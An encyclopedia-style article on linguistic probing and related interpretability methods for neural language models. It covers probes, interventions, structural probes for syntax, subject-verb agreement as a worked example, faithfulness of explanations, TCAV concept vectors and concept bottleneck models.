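# Linguistic probing and other ways of explaining what neural language models represent

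## Language models, hidden representations and kinds of explanation

Linguistic probing is a set of methods for finding out what a neural language model represents about the text it processes, for instance whether the numbers inside the model distinguish singular nouns from plural ones. It is part of a wider effort to explain neural networks, which are programs that learn their internal settings from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

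Researchers have tried to explain what language models represent in three main ways. They train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a linguistic property from the model's internal numbers. They alter those numbers and measure what happens to the output. They also look among the numbers for patterns that correspond to concepts a person would recognise. To follow any of this work, a reader needs to know which numbers a model computes and in what order.

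### How a language model predicts the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The text is first split into tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most common splitting method is based on the statistics of text compression, without regard to linguistic boundaries. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett (2025) studied in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two.

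Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers stored in its matrices, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. The algorithm uses no labels that mark words as nouns or subjects.

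Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors. The vector for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state, or representation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) lists the dimensions of seven models. GPT-2 XL, the oldest, has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, while Mistral 7B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096. If each word is one token, the five words "The keys to the cabinet" produce 240 hidden states in GPT-2 XL, or 384,000 numbers. Each hidden state is a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, the activation space of that layer. Researchers often look for a concept as a direction in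 this space, meaning a weighted combination of the 1,600 coordinates.

Each layer adds two things to the hidden state that it receives. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the update as a running sum (leaving aside some rescaling):

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that sum to one across the current position and all earlier ones. The head multiplies the hidden state at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results and adds it to the state at the current position. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear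 function to each number and compresses the list back to its original length. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for the numbers in that longer list. Others use "neuron" or "unit" for any single number in a hidden state.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state of the last token by another matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In models of this kind, a hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The model predicts the word after "The keys to the cabinet" using only the final hidden state at "cabinet", so "keys" can influence the verb only if attention heads move information about it to that position.

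Many probing studies examine BERT, a transformer from 2018. BERT computes the hidden state for each word using the words on both sides of it, which makes it better suited to analysing text than to generating it. Of the 160 studies of linguistic knowledge in transformers that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, 122 examined BERT or a version of it for a single language. Before transformers, researchers usually used recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sentence word by word and passes a hidden state from each word to the next.

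### The keys to the cabinet

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) made this phrase a test case in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. A language model passes the test if P(are) is greater than P(is) after those five words. Saying that a model "prefers" one verb means only that the model gives that verb a higher probability. A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, like "cabinet" here, is called an agreement attractor. To choose the correct verb regardless of attractors, a model has to register which nouns are plural and which noun is the subject.

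One can ask three separate questions about a model given this phrase: what it does, what its hidden states encode, and which of that encoded information it uses.

**What the model does** can be measured from its output alone. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that the largest language model available to them, an LSTM from Google, chose the wrong verb form in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. In 2025, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues tested agreement in 101 languages with *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect sentences. The models in their main comparison scored between 96% and 99.5% on English. The two studies used different sentences, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but current models get most English agreement right. Across the languages tested, attractors still narrowed the gap in probability between the correct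 and the incorrect sentence.

A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Linzen and colleagues trained a control network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the number of the verb with an error rate of only 4.2%, because the nouns alone are enough to predict it in most sentences. Michaelov and Arnett followed small language models through training and found that they use a series of shortcuts. At first, the models almost always give "is", the more frequent word, a higher probability than "are". They then begin to match the verb to the word just before it, so accuracy rises for plural subjects except when a singular noun comes between the subject and the verb. Accuracy improves for all types of sentence only later. A model in the middle phase would choose the correct verb after "The keys to the cabinets" but not after "The keys to the cabinet".

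Finer behavioural measures are useful but limited. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) measured the surprisal of the verb, which is −log₂ of its probability, in eleven transformers. In sentences such as "The slogan on the posters were", the plural attractor ("posters") lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, making that verb about five times as probable. Human readers similarly read the wrong verb faster when a plural noun precedes it. When the attractor was instead the noun that a relative clause modifies, the models diverged from one another and none reproduced the human pattern. A match between models and human readers in one construction is therefore weak evidence about the general procedure behind it.

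One kind of explanation describes what a model's hidden states encode. A property counts as encoded, or decodable, if a probe can predict it from the representation. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is singular or plural from the hidden state at "cabinet". Linzen and colleagues gave an early illustration without a probe. They trained an LSTM to predict the number of the upcoming verb, then plotted the activity of single units. One unit consistently stored the number of the main subject, and another tracked the number of the most recent noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the network therefore has both the plural of "keys" and the singular of "cabinet" available, and these favour different verbs. The plots cannot show which of the two units determines the prediction.

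**What the model uses.** A model counts as using a property if changing how it represents that property changes its output in the expected way. In the example, a researcher would alter the hidden states so that they represent the subject as singular, and check whether "is" becomes more probable than "are". Such a change, called an intervention, sets part of the model's internal state to a value it would not have taken on that input. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) did this for verb agreement in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, which covers 29 languages. They ran a model on a prompt with one subject pronoun, replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output for a different pronoun, and measured how far the prediction shifted towards the verb form that fits the second pronoun. Some heads shifted it markedly, and these tended to be the same heads across languages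 that mark agreement on the verb.

The last two questions can have different answers. For each of 67 English constructions, Kryvosheieva and colleagues located the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The selection was fairly consistent between two halves of the sentences, so the units do respond to grammar. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy in picking the grammatical sentence by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. But the drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 and only 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model. In the DeepSeek model, either the units that clearly distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences contributed almost nothing measurable to the judgement, or other units made up for their loss.

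The same problem is more serious for probes, because a probe is a separate program that doesn't affect the model's output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes two ways a successful probe can mislead. The model may not use the information the probe found, or the information may not be encoded in any interesting sense, because a powerful probe inferred it from other cues. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's result as a hypothesis about what the model uses, which an intervention or some other method must then confirm. This advice is sound, and much of the research since 2018 has tried to work out how to confirm such hypotheses.

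### Explainability, interpretability and faithfulness

Research on probing developed in computational linguistics. A neighbouring field, explainable AI (XAI), started from the more practical concern that people affected by an automated decision want to know the reasons for it. The two fields share many terms but do not agree on their meanings.

A workable distinction, close to the one López-Otal and colleagues draw, defines *explainability* as the capacity to give a person an understandable account of why a model produced its output. *Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how the model's internal computation leads to that output. Many authors use the terms differently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three incompatible positions in the literature: that interpretability is a precondition of explainability, that explainable models are interpretable by default but not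 the reverse, and that the words are synonyms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the terms but then states that it will use them interchangeably. Seven of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) saw no need to separate them. Readers can therefore infer little about the kind of evidence in a paper from which term it uses.

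*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classifies explanations in two ways. The first is by scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one prediction, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", while a *global* explanation describes how the model works regardless of the input, such as how it handles agreement in general. The second is by how the explanation is produced. A *self-explaining* model produces the explanation as part of making the prediction, while a *post-hoc* explanation requires a further operation afterwards.

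| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Attention weights shown alongside one prediction | A simple model fitted to the network's behaviour around one input |
| **Global** | A decision tree, which a person can read as a whole | A simple model fitted to the network's behaviour in general |

Of the 50 papers in that survey, 46 offered local explanations, which reflects the survey's focus on users who want a reason for a particular result. Most large language models are not self-explaining, though some researchers are trying to make them so. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes the training data, architecture and training objective to obtain a model whose output breaks down into contributions from human-readable concepts.

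Explanations also differ in the evidence they use. Input-output evidence comes from changing the input and observing the output, without examining the model's internals. For example, a researcher can replace "keys" with "key" and record the change in P(are). This shows that the word affects the prediction, but not how information about its grammatical number reaches the position where the model predicts the verb. Explaining that requires internal evidence from hidden states, attention heads or weights.

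An explanation based on a model's internals can still be wrong. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, and a convincing explanation may not be faithful. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw attention weights unfaithful as explanations. The weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so even if an attention head at "cabinet" places most of its weight on "keys", this may not explain why the model prefers "are". Explanations in the self-explaining column of the table are therefore not automatically faithful. The simple models in the post-hoc column may also be unfaithful because, as Danilevsky and colleagues warn, they may reach the same predictions as the network by completely different means.

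A probe is a post-hoc method that uses internal evidence. Researchers train and test it on many sentences, so its result is normally a global claim about what a layer encodes. An intervention is also post-hoc and internal, but it tests what the model uses. It can do this locally, for one prediction, or globally, when researchers average its effect over many inputs. The explanation "the model chose 'are' because its hidden state marks the subject as plural" is a claim about use, so a probe alone cannot show that it is faithful.

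## Classifiers that read grammar from hidden states, from 2015

### How a probing study works

A probing study uses two models and two datasets, and Belinkov introduces notation to distinguish them. The original model, f, trained on the original dataset, D_O, maps an input x to an output ŷ. For a language model, x is text and ŷ is a prediction of the next token. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe, g, maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a prediction of some property z. Researchers train and test the probe on a separate probing dataset, D_P, which pairs texts with the correct values of z.

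Suppose that the property is the number of the subject in phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The study then has four steps:

1. Researchers assemble D_P by labelling phrases. "The keys to the cabinet" gets the label *plural* and "The key to the cabinets" gets *singular*.
2. They run each phrase through f without changing its weights, and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer, such as GPT-2 XL's 1,600 numbers at "cabinet".
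3. They train g on part of D_P to predict the label from the saved numbers. The probe never receives the words themselves.
4. They measure how often g is right on the rest of D_P, and usually repeat the procedure for every layer.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the 1,600 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and predicts *plural* if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe classifies a phrase by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses linear probes to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. If the rows of a matrix X are hidden states and the rows of Y are the corresponding labels, a single formula gives the best weights:

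W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, which reduces overfitting to the training examples. The study also trains a small neural network on each layer as a second probe, because it can separate classes with a curved boundary and a linear probe can't. If the network succeeds and the linear probe fails, the layer encodes the property, but not linearly.

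Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), because it depends on the probe g and its dataset D_P as well as on the model f and its dataset D_O. In information theory, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between hidden states and the property, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the property. If half the subjects in D_P are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number is one bit, and a perfect probe removes all of it.

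### Early studies of words and sentences

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector regardless of the sentence around it. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by whether they improved a larger system. Predicting grammatical and semantic properties directly from the embeddings gave a more detailed evaluation, but it could not reveal anything about sentences. The vector for "keys" may mark the word as plural, but it is the same whether "keys" is the subject or the object.

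In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a recurrent translation network, which computes vectors that depend on context. Some earlier translation systems had explicit grammatical components, but this one had none, so they asked what syntax it had learned and how much. In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues studied the morphology that translation networks learn. Other groups probed sentence embeddings, which compress a whole sentence into one vector. Adi and colleagues tested for properties such as sentence length, and Conneau and colleagues (2018) tested for tense and the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree. Alain and Bengio had meanwhile proposed the same procedure for networks that classify images.

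These authors gave similar reasons for their work. Neural networks were doing well on practical tasks, but nobody could tell from a task score what the vectors contained. Testing the vectors for simple properties gave a more detailed measurement. The early studies of embeddings required only a list of properties to look for, not a theory of how the network did its job.

### Diagnostic classifiers and a test of two procedures

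Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema introduced the term "diagnostic classifier" in a 2016 workshop paper. In the extended version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), they used such classifiers to decide between two accounts of how a network computes its answer.

They replaced natural language with arithmetic, where the meaning of every phrase is known exactly. The vocabulary consisted of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and brackets. A recurrent network with a hidden state of only 15 numbers read an expression one symbol at a time and then predicted its value. It also did fairly well on expressions longer than those in its training data, although its errors grew with length.

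A network could solve the task in at least two ways. Under the *recursive* strategy, it works out each bracket separately, storing earlier results until it needs them. Under the *cumulative* strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It then has to track whether the surrounding minus signs have reversed the operation. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies hold different values along the way:

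| After reading | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the last bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict the recursive values from the hidden states and another to predict the cumulative values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the cumulative predictions correlated with the true values at r = 0.95, and the recursive predictions at only 0.52. Another classifier, which predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting, was right at least 98% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% of the time for expressions of nine.

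Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy. The classifiers for that strategy did very well when brackets nested to the left, as in ((5 − 7) − 2), and poorly when they nested to the right, as in (5 − (7 − 2)). Under the cumulative strategy, right-nested expressions should be easier, if there is any difference, because their brackets all close at the end and there is no earlier operation to recall. The network also made larger errors on right-nested expressions. The values read from its hidden states changed smoothly with every symbol, whereas a true running total stays constant until the next number.

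This design is stronger than a search for one property because it tests two competing hypotheses on the same hidden states with the same kind of classifier. A high correlation for the running total is more convincing when the other hypothesis does much worse on the same test. The study also examined individual units and found two whose activity jumped when the operation switched from addition to subtraction. The output weights showed that one of the two contributed almost nothing directly to the predicted value, so even in a network of 15 units, a visible signal was a poor guide to what determined the answer.

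### What authors inferred from their scores

Researchers drew different conclusions from a classifier's high score. Belinkov gives examples of studies that took it to show the *quality* of a representation, or the *readability* or *extractability* of the information in it, often without defining these terms. Conneau and colleagues took success at predicting tense to mean that the network stored tense in readable form. Hupkes and colleagues went further and treated a high score as an indication that the network computes the property.

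They favoured linear classifiers because their network's output layer was itself linear, so information that a linear classifier could read was in a form the output layer could also read. A more complex classifier might infer features that the network never used. This argument is sensible for the last hidden state of a small network, but weaker for the middle layers of a transformer, where later attention heads and feed-forward layers can process the state non-linearly before the model produces an output.

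When a classifier scored low, researchers concluded that the network did not represent the property. Adi and colleagues noted that the property might still be present, but not in a form useful to whatever takes the vector as input. A failed linear probe rules out only a linear encoding at that layer and token. From 2018, researchers also questioned what could be inferred from high scores, and Giulianelli and colleagues began using diagnostic classifiers to edit hidden states.

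### A probe for whole sentence structures

Most early probes predicted one label for a word or a sentence, but agreement depends on a relation between words. *Edge probing*, which Tenney and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a classifier to label the relation between two stretches of text from their representations. Given "keys" and "are", for example, it should output *subject*. The researcher has to specify which words to compare, so the method cannot show whether the hidden states encode which words are linked.

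Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for the links themselves. They started from dependency trees, in which every word except one attaches to another word. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. Take "The keys to the cabinet are", and a tree where the verb is the head and "cabinet" attaches to "keys". The order of the words and the shape of the tree then give different answers about which noun is closer to the verb:

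| Pair | Distance in the sentence (words) | Distance in the tree (links) |
|---|---|---|
| "keys" and "are" | 4 | 1 |
| "cabinet" and "are" | 1 | 2 |
| "keys" and "cabinet" | 3 | 1 |

A model whose hidden states reflected the tree distances would have what it needs to match the verb with "keys" and ignore "cabinet". Hewitt and Manning asked whether some linear transformation of the hidden states makes the distances between them equal the distances in the tree. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words, the predicted distance is

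d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In words, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by the matrix B and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. B is the only thing the probe learns, and one B has to serve for all sentences. Training minimises the gap between tree distance and predicted distance over all pairs of words in each sentence s, and then over all sentences:

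min over B of Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here d_T is the distance in the tree and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which contain more pairs, from dominating the result.

Squared distances can represent trees that ordinary distances cannot. Suppose B moves "keys" to the point (0, 0, 0), "are" to (1, 0, 0), "cabinet" to (0, 1, 0) and the first "The" to (0, 0, 1). The last three words are each one link from "keys", and their squared distance from it is 1. Any two of them are two links apart, and the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2, so every squared distance equals the number of links. Ordinary distances could not match the links, because three points that are each 1 away from "keys" cannot all be 2 away from one another. Hewitt and Manning found in their experiments that squared distances worked better, but left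 the reason as an open question. This geometry is at least part of the answer.

To turn predicted distances back into a tree, they joined the closest words first, allowing no loops, until every word was connected. They then counted how many links matched the trees that linguists had drawn for *Wall Street Journal* articles. A second probe predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector, which should be smallest for the word at the root. They tested both probes on BERT and on ELMo, an earlier model built from LSTMs.

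| Representation | Correct links (%) | Root word found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No model: each word joined to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
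| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The untrained LSTM is the most useful comparison because its weights are random and it has learned no grammar. The probe still recovers almost 60% of links from it, mostly by making simple changes to a chain that links each word to the next. BERT-large's 82.5% is about 23 percentage points higher, so the part of the result that requires a trained model is large, but considerably smaller than the full score. Hewitt and Manning also restricted B to fewer output dimensions and found no benefit beyond 64 or 128, so the tree information fits in a small part of BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional hidden space.

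A companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, applies the probe to agreement. In four example sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, the probe on BERT-large kept the subject close to the verb. This largely held even when the verb had the wrong number, so the model was probably not just pairing words of matching number. There were few examples, and the recovered trees contained other mistakes. BERT also had the verb in its input, whereas a language model choosing between "is" and "are" does not. According to the article, the probe tests whether a model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned syntax.

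### Findings on syntax, morphology and meaning

López-Otal and colleagues credit the structural probe with prompting much of the later research on grammar in transformers. Their review is the broadest summary of what that research found, although 145 of the 160 studies it covers examined English, often as the only language.

The evidence is best for syntax, the subject of 113 of the studies. Most report that transformers encode syntax more strongly than meaning, and that it appears earlier in training. But researchers found no conclusive evidence that models encode reflexive pronouns such as "herself", or subject-verb agreement for verb forms that are rare in the training text. A good result for a common verb such as "are" may therefore not extend to a rare verb in the same position.

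A more general objection is that word order and co-occurrence account for much of what looks like syntax. Sinha and colleagues trained models on text with the words shuffled, and the models still did well on later tasks. Lin and colleagues, however, found that the lower layers of transformers mainly encode the positions of words and that the higher layers shift towards a hierarchical encoding. The two results are compatible, because a task may need little syntax even if a model trained on ordinary text encodes it.

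There is less research on morphology, the form of words, and it has reached no general conclusion. The clearest results concern grammatical number. Lasri and colleagues found that in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, information about number passes from a noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8. In "The keys to the cabinet are", most of this information would reach "are" through other words in the sentence. They also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and for verbs, so a direction that separates "keys" from "key" may not separate "are" from "is". Tokenisation complicates all research on morphology because the same ending can be part of different tokens in different words.

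The findings on meaning are mixed. BERT distinguishes the senses of ambiguous words in English, French, Spanish and Greek, and it distinguishes literal from figurative uses of idioms. The results for negation are inconsistent. One study located the scope of "not" in particular layers of the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa (a BERT variant with a revised training procedure) but got no clear answer for the larger versions. Another model captured the syntax of scientific articles very well but their specialist concepts poorly. Only six studies dealt with discourse, too few to support conclusions.

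### Do layers specialise?

Researchers can train a probe on each layer of a model, so many have asked which layers make a property easiest to read. Tenney and colleagues made the influential proposal that BERT's layers follow the order of steps in traditional language-processing software, with grammatical analysis first and tasks such as resolving pronouns later. Niu and colleagues disputed this. López-Otal and colleagues found agreement across studies that the lower layers mostly encode information about individual words. Most studies of English BERT find syntax mainly in the middle layers, with some role for the lower ones. Studies disagree about whether meaning is found mainly in the lower, middle or upper layers.

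The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. One study that placed syntax in BERT's early layers examined only layers 1, 4, 8 and 12, and measured how few dimensions were enough to predict a property. A property can need the fewest dimensions in one layer and be predicted most accurately in another. A second study with a similar conclusion used a translation model with a six-layer encoder. Results also vary with training and language. Syntax was easiest to read from the last two layers of mBART, a multilingual model with a different training objective from BERT's. Russian models needed more layers than English or Korean ones to reach good scores on the same properties. A statement such as "syntax is in layer 7" therefore holds at most for one model, one language and one way of probing.

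The review covered work up to October 2024 and found no studies of newer models such as Llama, and few of any model that reads only from left to right. More recent work has begun to fill this gap. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, partly recovered and fell again near the end. This pattern contradicts the idea that a model gradually replaces words with meanings. Failures on two tests of undue sensitivity to wording were also most common in the middle layers, so the words may still influence a representation even when a probe has difficulty identifying them.

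### Probing recent language models

The Holmes benchmark, which Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, collects probing datasets so that researchers can compare models on a common set of properties. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses a streamlined version, FlashHolmes, with nearly 200 datasets. These cover morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning, but well over half concern syntax or semantics, so a score averaged over all of them mainly reflects those two.

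Probes can easily read simple grammatical distinctions from recent models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six models of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with one to nine billion weights. The probes were trained on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, and tested on a separate synthetic dataset. Given a randomly drawn grammatical sentence and a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, a probe scores the grammatical one higher 97% to 98% of the time. Success on a second dataset makes it less likely that the probes merely learned peculiarities of BLiMP.

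Whole syntax trees are harder to read from hidden states. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They also trained a *polar probe*, which adds predictions of each link's direction and type, for instance that one word is the subject of another. Earlier evaluations had averaged results over ordinary text. This study also tested the probes on 80,000 constructed sentences that varied one difficulty at a time. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", for example, adverbs separate the subject and verb without adding another noun.

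The probes recovered fewer links when the linked words were farther apart. With two words between a subject and its verb, the proportion of correctly recovered links fell by about 0.4. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten the probes did no better than distances between the unmodified hidden states. Accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, which suggests that the probes do not simply pick up familiar word combinations.

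In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, which gives an incorrect tree. Errors were more frequent when the two nouns had the same number, as in "The keys to the cabinets". The reverse is true when a model predicts a verb: it makes more errors when the nouns differ in number. If the model used the tree that the probe recovers to predict verbs, the two kinds of error should occur in the same sentences. The mismatch is evidence against this account, though the model may still rely on some other encoding of the subject.

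Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible causes of these errors. Most links in the probe's training text join adjacent words, so the probe may have learned to favour neighbours. The models may encode trees incompletely, or in a non-linear form that a linear probe distorts. Reading direction may also matter, since BERT, which reads in both directions, made somewhat fewer of these errors. Its state at "keys" can reflect the verb, whereas in Mistral and Llama only the state at the verb can carry information that links the two words.

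Probe results also agree poorly with behaviour across models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed 32 openly available transformers for syntax and separately tested whether each model preferred grammatical sentences across a range of English constructions. The probe scores failed to predict the test results, as they should have done if the probes measured the knowledge behind those preferences. Manning, who had helped devise the structural probe six years earlier, was a co-author.

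## Concept vectors in explainable AI, from 2018

Researchers in explainable AI, working mostly on images, developed nearly the same tool as the probe to answer a different question. Probing studies examined what a network represents, while Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a concept such as stripes matters when a network classifies a photo as a zebra. The usual explanation at the time was a saliency map, which marks how strongly the score for a class depends on each pixel. A saliency map covers only one image, and its user cannot choose which concept to examine. Kim and colleagues instead measured how strongly the score depends on a direction in activation space representing the concept. They presented this method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), at a machine learning conference in 2018.

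### Testing with concept activation vectors

TCAV has five steps:

1. The user collects examples of a concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random images. They need not come from the network's training data, and in one experiment 30 photos per concept were enough.
2. The user trains a linear probe to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, are the concept activation vector, v, which points towards the concept examples.
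3. For each image x of the class under study, the user computes the derivative of the class score along v. If a(x) is the activation vector and h is the part of the network that turns it into the score, the derivative is S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S(x) is positive.
5. The user repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5.

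The first two steps are ordinary probing, and the other three are new. Suppose, for illustration, that the layer has only two neurons, that the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and that the class contains four zebra photos:

| Photo | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along the stripes vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
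| D | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it would be the same if the derivative for photo B were 100 times larger.

The last step is necessary because any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. A random set might give (0.8, 0.6), which also scores 0.75 on these photos. It is just as likely to give the opposite vector, (−0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.25. Over many repetitions, the scores for a meaningless concept therefore average about 0.5, while those for a meaningful one should stay consistently above or below that. The test matters most near the end of a network. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, and any single vector not perpendicular to it scores exactly 0 or 1.

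Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. As expected, the concept "red" was relevant to the class "fire engine", and "stripes" to "zebra". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although neither network had class labels for gender.

They also built a test with an approximately known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network that relies on the picture should still do well when the captions are removed, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed accuracy on images without captions. Fifty people who judged two of the networks from saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The TCAV scores are good evidence that the method can distinguish two clearly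 separate cues in an image, but the test did not cover concepts that overlap.

### What TCAV adds to a probe

The derivative in TCAV measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept's direction in the hidden states, so it depends on the later layers as well, whereas a probe's accuracy depends only on the hidden states. For "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher could take the direction that separates plural from singular subjects at "cabinet" and compute the derivative of the logit for "are" along it. If changes along that direction did not affect the output of the later layers, the derivative would be zero, however accurate the probe was.

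TCAV never changes an activation and observes the result, although Kim and colleagues describe it as a perturbation method. It uses a derivative, which gives the rate of change for an infinitely small step, while a real change in a concept may be large. Suppose that moving a photo's activation a distance t along the stripes vector changes its zebra score by 0.4t − 0.3t². The derivative at the start is 0.4, so TCAV counts the photo as positive, yet a step of length 2 lowers the score by 0.4.

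The vector may also stand for more than its label suggests. When Kim and colleagues ranked striped images by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. A class that is sensitive to this vector may be sensitive to clothing.

### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach builds the concepts into the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer a single neuron per concept and trained each neuron to predict its concept. The rest of the network makes its prediction from these values alone. In their medical example, the network first estimates ten features of a knee x-ray, such as bone spurs, and then uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the network has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that value, and the network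 recalculates the grade. This is an intervention in the full sense, but it changes the network's estimate of the concept rather than the knee itself.

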